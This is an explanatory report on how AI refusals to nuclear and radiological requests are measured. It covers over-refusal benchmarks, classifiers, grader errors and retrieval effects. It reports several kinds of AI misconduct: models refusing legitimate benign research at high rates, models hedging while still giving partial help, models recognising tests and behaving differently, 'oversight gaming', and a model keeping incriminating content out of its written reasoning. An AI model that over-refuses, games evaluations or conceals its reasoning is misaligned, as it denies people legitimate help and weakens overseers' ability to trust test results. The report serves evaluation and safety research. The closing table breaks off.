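Many people in the nuclear field ask questions that could look alarming out of context. Students learn how a chain reaction works, reactor engineers study how a core behaves when its cooling fails so they can design for it, and medical physicists work out radiation doses for patients. Emergency planners need to understand how a dirty bomb attack might unfold to decide who should shelter and who should leave. IAEA inspectors need to understand how a state might divert nuclear material so they can detect it. Planners and inspectors are probably the most likely to be wrongly refused, because their work is about the harmful event itself.

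No developer seems to have published a count of refusals to nuclear students or professionals, so it is hard to say how often models turn them away.

The harm from a refusal also depends on how people use the model. A student who gets a refusal can open a textbook, but in an automated research process, where a model carries out a chain of steps, one refusal can stop the whole job.

### Youden's *J*

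Youden's *J* combines the two error rates in one number. It comes from diagnostic medicine, where it summarises how well a test separates sick people from healthy ones. For refusals, it is:

*J* = detection rate − false positive rate

The three cut-offs above give *J* values of 0.69, 0.82 and 0.59. The better classifier, which blocks 97% of harmful requests and 3% of legitimate ones, scores 0.94.

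A model that refuses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, because its refusal rates for harmful and legitimate requests are both 100%. A model that refuses nothing also scores 0, as does one that refuses 30% of requests at random. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses legitimate requests more often than harmful ones has a negative score.

*J* is a good guard against mistaking blanket refusal for safety, but it gives a percentage point of missed harm the same weight as a percentage point of over-refusal. Take two invented models. Model A blocks 99% of harmful requests and 19% of legitimate ones, while Model B blocks 81% and 1%. Both have a *J* of 0.80. Now give each of them 100,000 nuclear requests, 100 of which are harmful:

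| | Harmful requests answered | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 18,981 |
| Model B | 19 | 999 |

Model A stops 18 more harmful requests but blocks 17,982 more legitimate ones, or 999 for each additional harmful request it stops. That trade-off is worthwhile if answers to the harmful requests would bring someone materially closer to a nuclear explosion, but not if they would only repeat what is in an encyclopaedia. *J* can't be used to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile because it ignores how common harmful requests are and how much damage an answer could do.

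### How RefusalBench matched its prompts

Researchers have measured over-refusal for several years. XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts, showed that models refuse harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench extended the approach to 80,000 prompts and found, across 32 models, that safer models tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

Neither benchmark varied the danger of a request while holding the task steady. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, did this for biology. They wrote 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins, arranged in 47 matched triples. The three prompts in a triple ask for the same kind of work on different targets:

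- The benign prompt concerns a human protein with no biosecurity warning attached.
- The borderline prompt concerns a protein from a more dangerous organism, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis.
- The dual-use prompt concerns a toxin, or a protein from an organism that is under special US controls or needs the highest level of laboratory containment.

If a model answers the first prompt and refuses the third, the target is the most likely reason. In an ordinary test set, the harmful and benign prompts may also differ in length, tone and subject, so a model can appear to tell harmful requests from benign ones when it is only responding to style.

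In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues gave each of 19 models every prompt five times, along with a short standing instruction to be a helpful research assistant. A panel of other AI models then sorted the answers into full help, partial help, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no real response. The paper defines refusal differently in different sections, but its main results combine direct and indirect refusals.

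A separate set of 15 prompts contained openly harmful requests with no medical or defensive purpose. Any well-behaved model should refuse these. Weidener and colleagues keep the wording of these prompts private.

### From 0.1% to 94.6%

On the 141 main prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table shows eight of the 19 models, with *J* calculated from the benign and dual-use columns.

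| Model | All main prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | *J* | 15 harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
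| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.00 | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate but scored near zero on *J*, because it refused benign prompts nearly as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but had the highest *J*. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 gives no over-refusal rate, so the 3.0% rate reported here is useful outside evidence, at least for protein design.

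Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt in RefusalBench, but Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts more than twice as often. Weidener and colleagues call this a step backwards in calibration. A stricter filter might still be better at catching disguised requests, which RefusalBench did not test.

Where a company was based did not predict how often its models refused, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. After allowing for the type of task and the level of risk, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher with Anthropic's service than with other providers. This estimate is rough because only four of the models were Anthropic's, and the most cautious 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 78.

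These figures describe Anthropic's whole service more than the Claude models. Weidener and colleagues used the companies' live interfaces, and every Anthropic refusal of the 15 harmful prompts came back as filtered content. Anthropic turns such filters off for its own refusal tests, which also cover a much wider range of subjects. These differences help explain why Anthropic reports over-refusal below 2% for recent models, while Opus 4.7 refused three-quarters of the benign prompts in this study.

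A smaller experiment with 36 of the prompts shows how easily a developer can change how often a model refuses. Amazon's Nova Pro refused none of them under three sets of neutral or encouraging instructions. When the instructions told it to decline anything that might help create harmful biological agents, and to refuse when in doubt, it refused 86.7%. Two-thirds of the prompts were borderline or dual-use, so even if Nova Pro refused all of those, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones.

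### Which requests should a model refuse?

A high *J* is good only if the model should refuse the dual-use prompts, which is disputable. In Weidener and colleagues' example triple, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a target. In the dual-use version, the target is a bacterial toxin, so the protein might be the start of an antidote or a detection kit. RefusalBench still counts a refusal as a correct detection, so a model that helps loses points.

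Because the choice of prompts matters, Weidener and colleagues also calculate *J* with the 15 openly harmful prompts in place of the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 stays first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rises from eighth place to second as its score goes from 0.13 to 0.92. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super goes from 0.06 to 0.89. Both models usually refuse openly harmful requests but rarely refuse research on a dangerous target. People who think such research deserves help would call them well calibrated, while those who fear misuse would call them lax.

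The harmful prompts also reveal which models refuse almost nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. But a perfect score on this set is weaker evidence than 75 separate refusals would be, because the 75 answers come from only 15 prompts and are not independent. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a model that refused all 15 prompts could still fail on up to about a fifth of similar ones.

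Other features of the study call for some caution:

- All five authors work for a company called Applied Scientific Intelligence, and they write from the standpoint of researchers whose automated work gets blocked. They have published the main prompts and their code, so others can check the results.
- The matching is imperfect. In the printed example, the wording varies a little between versions, and the dual-use prompt states outright that the toxin is a "select agent", the US government's term for the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. A model could react to the label without understanding the biology.
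- Each level of risk has only 47 prompts, so one prompt is worth about two percentage points.

Even so, these weaknesses can't explain why some models answered nearly all the benign prompts while others refused most of them.

### Hedging but helping

Counting refusals also misses answers that fall between refusing and fully helping. Nine of the 18 most advanced models in the study refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help in at least 10% of their answers. Weidener and colleagues call this pattern "hedge-but-help". Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the clearest case, with partial help in 64.3% of its answers to these prompts. DeepSeek R1 never refused a dual-use prompt but hedged in 36.2% of its answers.

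The partial help category can include both a complete procedure with a disclaimer on top, which is a failure, and a harmless overview that leaves out the dangerous part, which is close to what OpenAI calls a safe completion. The judges linked only about a third of the nine models' partial answers to a concern about safety or misuse. Many of the others may have hedged for ordinary reasons, such as missing information. Weidener and colleagues have not yet graded how useful the partial answers would be to someone with bad intentions, so the results are a reason to read these answers closely but don't yet show how dangerous they are.

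### Is there a nuclear equivalent?

No public benchmark seems to do for nuclear and radiological requests what RefusalBench does for biology. Recent nuclear benchmarks measure knowledge. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) tests models on nuclear engineering questions and finds that they do better on true-or-false items than on complex calculations. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses part of the written exam that US reactor operators must pass. A good score on either shows that a model can answer legitimate technical questions, but not which requests it would refuse.

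FORTRESS, a 2025 benchmark from Scale AI, pairs risky prompts with benign versions and scores models on both. One of its three domains covers CBRN weapons and explosives. The overall scores showed the familiar trade-off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score but the highest over-refusal score, while DeepSeek R1 had the highest risk score and almost never refused a benign prompt. Because each domain is scored as a whole, the scores can't show how a model responds to nuclear requests in particular.

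The biology results are a poor substitute for nuclear ones. RefusalBench sorts its prompts using official lists of dangerous organisms, but in nuclear work a safety review and a sabotage plan can involve the same reactor or radioactive source. Companies also put more effort into biological filters than nuclear ones, so a model that refuses too many questions about proteins may well answer questions about reactors freely.

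### Giving partial answers on purpose

Developers have several ways to reduce over-refusal besides relaxing the rules on what a model should refuse. One is to train the model to give safe completions. Yuan and colleagues report that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training for refusals, especially on dual-use subjects.

A general answer about how radioactive contamination spreads and how to protect people might be all an emergency planner needs. A reactor engineer is more likely to need the exact detail that a safe completion would leave out. The method therefore makes caution less of an obstacle for some professionals but does little for others. It also depends on the model correctly identifying which details are dangerous, and when the model gets that wrong, the result is hedge-but-help.

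### Judging the content instead of the stated purpose

Another approach is to base refusals on the technical substance of a request rather than on what users say about themselves. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose this in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, because anyone can invent a respectable purpose. They describe two requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage that differed only in their opening words. Three leading models refused one and carried out the other.

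Most of the researchers work at Irregular, an AI security company. With cybersecurity experts, they settled on five properties to assess:

- how much of a harmful action the model would be carrying out
- how much harm the action could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users make such a request

The framework assesses harm one answer at a time, because a few capable attackers do most of the damage, but adds up the benefit across everyone who might ask. Linder and colleagues don't say where to set the threshold for refusing, which depends on how much risk a company will accept.

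Nobody appears to have tested the framework on nuclear requests, but part of its reasoning applies to them. It would favour answering reactor physics coursework questions, since students often ask them and the answers contribute little to an attack. Questions about a particular site's defences would remain difficult to judge, since a guard and a thief may want the same information. Judging requests one by one also misses a user who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking questions, and Linder and colleagues say developers need other controls for this.

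Ignoring a user's stated purpose could also keep models from penalizing honest users who explain their work. In the smaller RefusalBench experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of benign prompts under the original instructions and 61.7% when the instructions described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. These figures come from only 12 benign prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But Anthropic saw something similar in its older Sonnet 4.5, which treated elaborate justifications as suspicious.

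A stated plan to hurt people is still a good reason to refuse.

### Narrower classifiers

A developer can also make its classifiers more precise. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a two-stage filter for CBRN requests. The first stage checks every conversation using very little compute and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a more capable classifier. Because the first stage only passes conversations on, wrongly flagging one takes extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

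Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it block anyone. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. They compare this with 0.38% for an earlier system in a 2025 paper, but their own version of that earlier system refused only 0.073%, which makes the improvement much smaller. Another design they tried refused 0.036% but took about eight times as much compute to run as the final one.

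An overall refusal rate of 0.05% can include a much higher rate for scientific queries, because nearly all traffic has nothing to do with weapons or the sciences behind them. If, hypothetically, one query in 200 touched on those sciences and every refusal fell on that group, the filter would block 10% of it. Those refusals would repeatedly affect the same few chemists, biologists and nuclear engineers, though some would be correct. A reactor engineer can't learn much from the overall rate without separate figures for each subject.

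Anthropic started by refusing too much with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that it deliberately blocked a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless, because it had found that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon and the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests set off the new version.

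The change addressed a commercial problem as well as a scientific one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that developers had complained about the interruptions, and that one company's customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no detection rate. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the 85% fall in interventions came from a much better classifier, a looser standard for what to block, or some of both.

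### Falling back to a weaker model

When Fable 5's filters block a request, the user usually still gets an answer, because the system passes the request to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Each false alarm is therefore less disruptive, so a developer can tolerate more of them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Like the 0.05% figure, that average includes the many users who never ask about biology.

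Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, found the visible filters frustrating but defensible. It objected far more strongly to a separate measure that, without telling users, made Fable 5 less useful for building rival AI models. A nuclear engineer who knows that a weaker model has answered can at least check the work or go elsewhere.

Fallback also hindered outside testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't notice the switch would have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

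Anthropic's launch announcement listed cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities as subjects for fallback, but not nuclear or radiological requests. Falling back to a weaker model might suit those requests less well, because it works when the danger comes from abilities only the stronger model has. If the main risk is that a model collects and explains public information for a novice, as Amazon's radiological result suggests, a weaker model may do that nearly as well.

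### Verified access for professionals

The remaining option is to find out who is asking. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access with fewer blocks for security professionals, while the company's generally available models refuse most cybersecurity work. A similar programme covers the life sciences, and the company offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to organisations it has vetted.

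OpenAI has comparable arrangements for biology. Organisations that apply through its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must describe themselves and their planned work. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions, OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

Vetting users changes the trade-off. In the earlier example, where one request in 1,000 was harmful, Model A blocked 999 more legitimate requests than Model B for each extra harmful one it stopped. If only one in 100,000 requests from vetted users were harmful, it would block 99,999 more. A developer could then reasonably choose the looser Model B for vetted users and keep Model A for everyone else. The developer would still have to guard against stolen accounts and against insiders, who may have both the credentials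 and access to the material.

These programmes cover cybersecurity and biology. Similar ones might suit nuclear work, because regulators already license many of the organisations that handle radioactive material. Hospitals, power companies and inspectorates could prove who they are fairly easily. A student working alone through a reactor physics course usually could not, and would still face the stricter limits.

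## Why can a model score well and still give dangerous help?

Anthropic's score of 99.53% for Fable 5.1 on claude.ai means a grader found almost none of the model's answers to one set of prompts harmful. The model could still help with a dangerous nuclear or radiological request if its few failures were concentrated in that subject, or if the test included no prompt like the user's. The grader may also have missed harmful answers, or the model may behave differently outside a test.

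### Averages hide weak areas

An overall failure rate limits how badly a model can have done on any one part of a test, but the limit is loose when the part is small:

largest possible failure rate = overall failure rate / that part's share of the prompts

For Fable 5.1 on claude.ai, the limit is about 7.5% for any one of 16 equally weighted policy areas.

The real breakdown differs from this illustration. Anthropic publishes separate claude.ai results for three areas. The model failed on 0.57% of prompts about disordered eating, 0.02% of those about child safety and none of those about suicide and self-harm. These results lower the limit for any other area to about 6.9%.

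The limit rises quickly for smaller parts of the test. If nuclear and radiological prompts made up a quarter of one area, the model could have failed on up to 30% of them. For one area in one of the seven test languages, the limit would be about 53%.

Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts from each area and would very probably notice failures on that scale. Their comments on Fable 5.1 mention biological weapons and violent extremism but not nuclear or radiological weapons. That suggests they saw no large change in the nuclear and radiological areas, but readers have no number to check.

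OpenAI reports a score for each category of harm, but the categories can be broad. One category in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), "illicit/violent", could cover anything from a street assault to a radiological weapon.

A failure rate also gives a trivial lapse the same weight as a dangerous one. One of the GPT-5 models did significantly worse than its predecessor on sexual exploitation, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and judged the violations low in severity. With weapons, the rate could instead understate the danger. A developer might report the same failure rate for two successive models even though the newer one had more technical knowledge and its few failures were far more useful to an attacker.

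### Requests that fit no category

Developers usually organise their tests by type of harm, such as biological weapons or fraud. A question relevant to the security of a nuclear facility may look like ordinary engineering, logistics or computer work, so a test organised by weapon type may omit it.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a public benchmark, shows how this can happen. An AI model read Wikipedia articles and wrote harmful questions, with instructions to keep only those that were unsafe, realistic and answerable from the article. The resulting 987 questions fall into 20 categories, with 304 about explosives and 135 about cyberattacks but only seven about radiological weapons. There is no separate category for nuclear weapons, facility security or illicit nuclear material. The benchmark probably also leaves out dangerous questions that look innocent, since the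 model had to recognise a question as unsafe to keep it.

The headings developers use for capability tests leave similar gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) groups these tests under biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A question about a power station's computer network might come under cybersecurity, but one about illicit radioactive material has no obvious place.

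Anthropic addressed a similar problem in its tests on influence operations. Its older test focused on overt requests, such as creating fake accounts or bot networks. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced it with 16 scenarios that each produce ten conversations. Some of the requests look like routine work, such as debugging code, editing text or organizing data, and the simulated user reveals the deception gradually. Anthropic describes no similar set of conversations about nuclear facilities.

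OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with conversations in which the user's intent is clear from the whole exchange but not from any single message. These tests cover self-harm and violent activities, and OpenAI reports large gains over earlier models. The same design would suit tests on facility security.

It would also be hard to apply fairly, because the people who run and protect a plant ask similar questions. A useful test would have to pair each harmful conversation with a matching legitimate one and include enough context to tell them apart. Even then, nobody could decide some cases from the text alone.

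### Refusals followed by help

A model can decline a request and still give away part of what the user wanted. In one case Anthropic describes, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for an injection but then gave specific details about how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's grader counted many such answers as failures. Anthropic had already reported a similar problem in July, saying that Claude Opus 5 gave longer and more detailed answers than was desirable in some conversations about reducing harm.

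A test that recorded only whether the model refused would count the injection answer as a success. So the grader has to judge how much detail an answer gives, as with safe completions and the hedged answers RefusalBench found in biology.

Long conversations give the model more opportunities to say too much. On single prompts about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave a harmless response 99.30% of the time, but it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of longer conversations on the subject (margin of error 14 points). On claude.ai, the figures were 100% and 94%. One poor answer is enough to fail a whole conversation, but the reviewers also found weaknesses in the model, which sometimes relaxed its own limits and was somewhat more willing than Mythos 5 to accept an explanation that made a harmful request seem legitimate.

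Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model kept refusing the most harmful steps even when it had gone further than they wanted on other parts of the subject. In one influence operation, it helped with the messages but refused to plan the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

Refusing to give the last step is a strong protection when that step is the hard part. It may be weaker for radiological requests if, as Amazon's result suggests, a model helps novices mainly by organising and explaining public information. This help is spread over the whole conversation, so a user could benefit a great deal before asking for anything the model would refuse.

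In some child safety conversations, Anthropic's model gave specific details that the company considered harmless because they also appear in published material on protecting children. The same reasoning would excuse most answers to nuclear questions.

### Graders that mistake answers for refusals

Developers use AI models to grade the answers, so a model can score well because the grader made mistakes. RAG-Safety-Bench checks this directly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser collected 6,920 responses to harmful questions from five small open models, and automated labelling classed 4,065 of them as refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then sorted the refusals by reason, such as safety or a lack of information.

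Two people independently labelled a sample of 100 responses. One agreed with the AI grader in 84% of cases and the other in 85%, while they agreed with each other in 92%. When they disagreed with the grader, they almost always thought the model had not refused at all. In a typical disagreement, the model apologised for lacking the necessary documents, then gave an informative answer.

Errors in that direction make a model look safer than it is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a grader labels 950 out of 1,000 responses to harmful prompts as refusals, but 15% of those 950 are actually answers. The developer would report that the model answered 50 prompts, when it had answered about 190. Some of the extra answers might be harmless, and the error rate could differ for larger models or for a grader with better instructions.

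Anthropic's grader seems to err in the other direction, because it is designed to flag borderline answers. Readers therefore can't use one developer's error rate to correct another's score.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser also compared three automated safety judges, which label responses as safe or unsafe: Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

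κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction is important because most responses are safe, so two judges that each flagged 15% of responses at random would still agree about 75% of the time. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

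LlamaGuard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance. ShieldGemma agreed only moderately with the other two, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. For radiological weapons, the three judges rated 140 responses, which came from asking five models seven questions in four conditions. LlamaGuard flagged 20.0% as unsafe, WildGuard 25.0% and ShieldGemma 32.1%. A developer could therefore report 28 unsafe answers or 45, depending on which judge it used.

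The judges also missed some types of harm. ShieldGemma flagged 4.2% of responses about cyberattacks, compared with 24.0% for LlamaGuard and 22.2% for WildGuard, and it flagged almost no responses about fraud. The researchers ran ShieldGemma with four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, none of which is specifically about computer crime or fraud. For the same reason, a grader that checks only for weapons information could miss a harmful answer about a nuclear site's computer systems.

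The researchers recommend using several judges and human oversight. They counted a response as unsafe only if at least two of the three judges flagged it. The judges mostly agreed on broad trends, such as which conditions produced more harmful answers, so their disagreement is a bigger problem for exact scores than for comparisons between models.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. When OpenAI checked an AI grader of GPT-5's factual accuracy, people agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people had. Human reviewers are likely to miss problems in nuclear answers as well, because someone without specialist training may not notice which detail is dangerous.

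### When a model can consult documents

Most refusal tests give the model only a question, but many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a collection of documents, such as a company's files, and gives the model the relevant texts along with the user's question.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested how this affects safety. They asked models a balanced selection of 346 of their harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, with a document containing at least part of the answer, with documents on the same topic that did not contain it, and with unrelated documents. They supplied the documents themselves, so a poor search engine could not make a model look safe. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer correctly.

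| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Documents on the topic | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model answered far more harmful questions correctly when it was given the answer. The safety judges, who assessed harm rather than accuracy, recorded lower rates but the same rise. Radiological weapons were among the categories with the largest increases.

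How safe the models ranked without documents did not reliably predict how they ranked with them. The judges rated Qwen the third safest of the five models when it had no documents and the least safe when its documents contained the answer. Phi-4 was the safest in both conditions. Qwen also gave more harmful responses when it had documents on the topic that did not contain the answer than when it had none.

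The reassuring results in the last column of the table are mostly not evidence of good judgement. The researchers had told the models to answer only from the documents, and with unrelated texts the models often declined because they couldn't find the information. A developer that counted every such response as a refusal would give a model its best safety score when the documents contained nothing useful.

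The researchers tested small models without the filters that a commercial product would have. They did not test commercial models because the questions would have broken the terms of service. Models that did better on harmless document questions also tended to answer fewer of the harmful ones, so larger models may resist better, but five models are too few to establish a trend. Every answer came from Wikipedia, so the models may have given users little they could not have found alone.

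The finding is still relevant to nuclear work, where the most sensitive information is often about a particular site. When an organisation connects a model to its internal records, the model can access information that was not in its training data. The developer tested refusals without those records, so the refusal score is weak evidence of how the model would handle them.

### Tests that stop telling models apart

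Developers call a refusal test saturated when nearly every model gets nearly every prompt right. The test may still be worth running, because a sudden drop in scores would reveal a fault, but it no longer shows whether a new model is safer than the last one.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content, so the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. It said it would soon stop publishing the results and rely on its harder Production Benchmarks, which use multi-turn conversations.

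Harder tests are more informative partly for statistical reasons. To distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 10% one, a developer needs roughly 200 prompts per model, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To distinguish 0.2% from 0.1%, it needs about 23,500. When both models rarely fail, a test of ordinary size can't reliably show that one fails twice as often as the other.

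Classifier tests also become less informative once a classifier catches every harmful example in them. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers did this in one of Anthropic's tests. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar examples they would miss.

A high score on a capability test is a warning, but it may not prove that a model is dangerous. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the targets were simulated people.

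Nuclear test prompts that no longer give useful results would be especially expensive to replace. Real user traffic presumably contains too few serious cases to draw on, so a developer would probably have to pay specialists to write new prompts.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Recent models increasingly show signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

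A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic also looks at the model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews transcripts from the company's alignment tests, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that 32% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

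The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour. Some arithmetic shows why that estimate is needed. Let *a* be the share of test prompts that the model recognises, *t* its refusal rate on those prompts, and *r* its refusal rate when it thinks a request is real. If real users' requests never look like tests to it, then:

measured rate − real rate = *a* × (*t* − *r*)

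Suppose that a model recognises 40% of harmful test prompts as tests, refuses 99% of those, and refuses 95% of requests that it takes to be real. It would score 96.6% on the test, a failure rate of 3.4%, but its failure rate in real use would be 5%. If it refused both kinds of request at the same rate, recognising tests would not affect its score, however often it did so. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude encourages the model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

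An informal experiment suggests that, in at least one setting, telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026, on LessWrong) describes an artificial task that tempts a model to take an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

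The post calls the work very tentative, and the result comes from a single task that tested cheating, not refusals. A model might refuse harmful requests equally often in both settings because refusing is routine for it. The effect could even be reversed if a model answered a harmful prompt because it judged the situation artificial and the answer harmless.

OpenAI has encountered a slightly different form of the problem. It uses the term "metagaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the point of the test. OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra six days after publication to stress that the measurements cover only what the model writes in its reasoning. It added that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other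 settings.

A model's written reasoning may become a less complete record of its thinking. OpenAI found that Astra could control the content of its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and was less likely to include incriminating information. If a future model rarely mentions being tested, that could therefore mean either that it rarely recognizes tests or that it leaves this out of its reasoning.

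Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by using realistic prompts, as OpenAI does when it builds tests from real conversations. A blunt request for a weapon, with no background or plausible user, is probably among the easiest tests to spot.

### The model without its safeguards

Testing the model alone usually makes the finished product look less safe than it is. Anthropic leaves its real-time monitoring and its later investigations of suspicious use out of its tests. When it tested technical requests connected with child abuse material, a small number of the model's answers gave some help, and adding safeguards such as the cybersecurity classifiers made those answers less frequent.

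OpenAI also adds several layers of safeguards to Astra. One combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations, which a test of isolated prompts can't reproduce. OpenAI has trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. People who try to defeat a model's refusals may succeed where ordinary test prompts fail, so developers test for this separately.

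If a model answers a share *u* of harmful prompts and a classifier blocks a share *d* of those answers, the share that reaches the user is:

*u* × (1 − *d*)

Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful prompts when tested without a system prompt. If a classifier blocked 95% of those failures (a hypothetical figure), the failures that reached the user would come from about 0.27% of harmful prompts.

The calculation is easy to misuse because *d* has to be measured on the prompts that the model got wrong. A classifier might catch 95% of all harmful prompts but only half of the ones the model got wrong, since a request that looks ordinary enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier. The share reaching the user would then be about 2.7%, ten times the result from using 95% for *d*. The model and classifier are most likely to miss the same prompts when the requests are adjacent ones,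 such as those about facility security.

Testing the model alone can also hide over-refusal. Without a system prompt, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of the benign prompts in Anthropic's tests. But the outside testing firm Vals AI reported that the released product refused nearly 100% of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The two sets of questions differed, but the filters probably cause most of the gap.

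Nuclear and radiological requests may get less of this extra protection than biological ones. Anthropic did not list them among the topics covered by Fable 5's filters at launch, and its nuclear classifier seems only to monitor conversations, not block answers. When no filter blocks a dangerous answer, the main safeguard is the model's own refusal.

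## What do developers publish about these tests, and what do they withhold?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Amazon all publish safety documents about their models, but none publishes a separate refusal score for nuclear or radiological requests. They also don't publish most of the prompts or the detailed grading instructions. Withholding this material sometimes keeps dangerous information from attackers and sometimes only protects a company's work from competitors, but developers rarely explain which reason applies to a particular omission.

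### Reasons for withholding

There are five main reasons to withhold part of a test, and they do not apply equally to prompts, scores and methods.

| Reason | Prompts | Scores | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Often applies | Rarely applies | Applies to grading rules based on classified facts |
| Prompts that would themselves instruct | Applies to detailed prompts | Does not apply | Applies to sample answers and detailed rubrics |
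| Loss of value if models train on the test | Applies | Applies only to scores for single questions | Rarely applies |
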